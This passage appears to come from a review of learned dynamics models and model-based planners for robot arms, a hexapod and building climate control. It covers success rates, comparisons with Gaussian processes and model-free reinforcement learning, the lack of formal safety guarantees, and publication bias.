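The columns of V are the main directions in which the recorded sequences vary, and Λ contains the variances along them. The vector ε contains independent standard normal random numbers, and s = 0.6 sets the width of the search. In the simulated tests, 13 directions accounted for 98% of the variation in sequences of 60 numbers. If successive movements in the recordings usually point the same way, those in the samples do too, so the planner rarely tries a jerky sequence. The planner never changes the gripper command.

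Replacing these patterns with generic smooth noise lowered the success rate on four simulated tasks from 80.9% to 76.2%. The method restricts the actions but not the states in which the planner uses them, so the planner can still choose an ordinary movement near an object where the training data contains few or no examples of it.

The world model for the lunchbox was trained on 120 runs of the policy, the 105 demonstrations and 45 minutes of other recordings. The policy alone succeeded in 40% of the 120 runs, and with the planner it succeeded in 60% of 50 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 4 to 36 percentage points. The planner never intervened in 16 of the 50 runs, and all 16 succeeded. It intervened in the other 34, and 14 of those succeeded. All the failures therefore came in runs where the planner had detected trouble but its correction did not work.

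Each planning cycle took 108 milliseconds and produced four control steps. This was fast enough to keep the arm moving, although it completed 20% fewer steps within the time limit.

The hardware test cannot show how often the planner caused a failure in a run that would have succeeded without it, because nobody can repeat a real run exactly. In simulation, where exact repeats are possible, the planner turned 369 of 3,000 runs from failures into successes and 102 from successes into failures, raising the overall success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. On one task, the model predicted that grasps of a thin wine bottle would succeed when they failed, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over.

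### Network models and the alternatives

Networks have helped most where physical equations leave out something important, such as the airflow around Salzmann and colleagues' racing drone and Kübel and colleagues' omnidirectional robot. The main advantage for the arms was that the planner could work from camera images. In the Swiss apartment, simple physics described the heat flow well, and the network was less accurate than the linear formula.

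Gaussian processes give better-founded uncertainty estimates than neural networks but have difficulty with many inputs and abrupt changes. In *Model-based reinforcement learning with neural network dynamics*, Nagabandi and Kahn (2017) cite these difficulties as a reason to use a network on robots whose feet strike the ground. They did not test a Gaussian process on the hexapod, so their argument has no direct experimental support there. On Salzmann and colleagues' drone, the network was clearly better than a Gaussian process only on the faster of two paths.

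Model-free reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, without a model for planning. Nagabandi and Kahn acknowledge that their model-based controller performed much worse than a very good model-free learner that had thousands of times more experience. That comparison used simulated robots, where so much experience is easy to collect. Schoellig and colleagues cite drone racing and four-legged walking as successes of reinforcement learning, often with training in simulation. A learned dynamics model is therefore most attractive when there is no good simulator and real data are scarce, as with the hexapod.

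The two approaches can also be combined. Mulayim and colleagues list a 30-day trial of a model-free policy in a Swiss residential unit. The policy was trained using a network with built-in physical constraints as the simulator, and it cut energy use by 26% to 32% without reducing comfort.

### Guarantees and safety measures

None of the robot-arm or hexapod controllers relied on a formal guarantee of stability or safety. The hexapod's planner had no terminal set and left no margin for model error. V-JEPA 2-AC's limit on the size of each action did not come from an error bound. Crosby and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee that an intervention will help.

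The experiments tested some of the assumptions behind the theory. The results on carpet and styrofoam show that an error bound measured on one surface could not safely be applied to the other. With motion-capture cameras, the hexapod experiments came close to meeting the assumption that sensors measure the state, but a robot outside the laboratory would not have those cameras. In the apartment, the convex models guaranteed a globally optimal plan but not comfort in the real rooms. In earlier experiments with the random forest and the network, temperatures stayed within their limits most of the time.

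In practice, protection came from simpler measures and from the machines themselves. The hexapod weighed only 30 grams, so it could do little damage, and a separate loop regulated its leg speed 1,000 times per second. V-JEPA 2-AC sent each command only after the previous movement had finished. In the Indiana house, the controllers only changed the thermostat setting, and the thermostat still ran the heat pump. These measures would not be enough for a fast car or a reactor near its temperature limit.

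### Failures and missing results

Some reported failures had little to do with prediction. Mulayim and colleagues first planned to use Gnu-RL, an existing learning controller, but practical limitations made it unworkable in the house. They also describe a comparison in a commercial test building, where a data-driven predictive controller cut energy use by over 50% and a reinforcement learning controller cut it by 48%. Many of the controller failures there came from communication errors between programs.

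Published results probably overstate how well these methods work, because researchers have more reason to write up a success and can choose a set-up that suits their method. Papers often report a failure only when they also offer a remedy. For example, the 0% pick-and-place result for single-level planning comes from the paper that introduced the two-level planner. The teams that developed the methods also ran most of these tests, and few outsiders can repeat them. Schoellig and colleagues found that only 38 of 182 papers in a decade of conference sessions on learning-based control released their code. They call for shared benchmarks that compare data requirements, robustness and safety as well as task performance.
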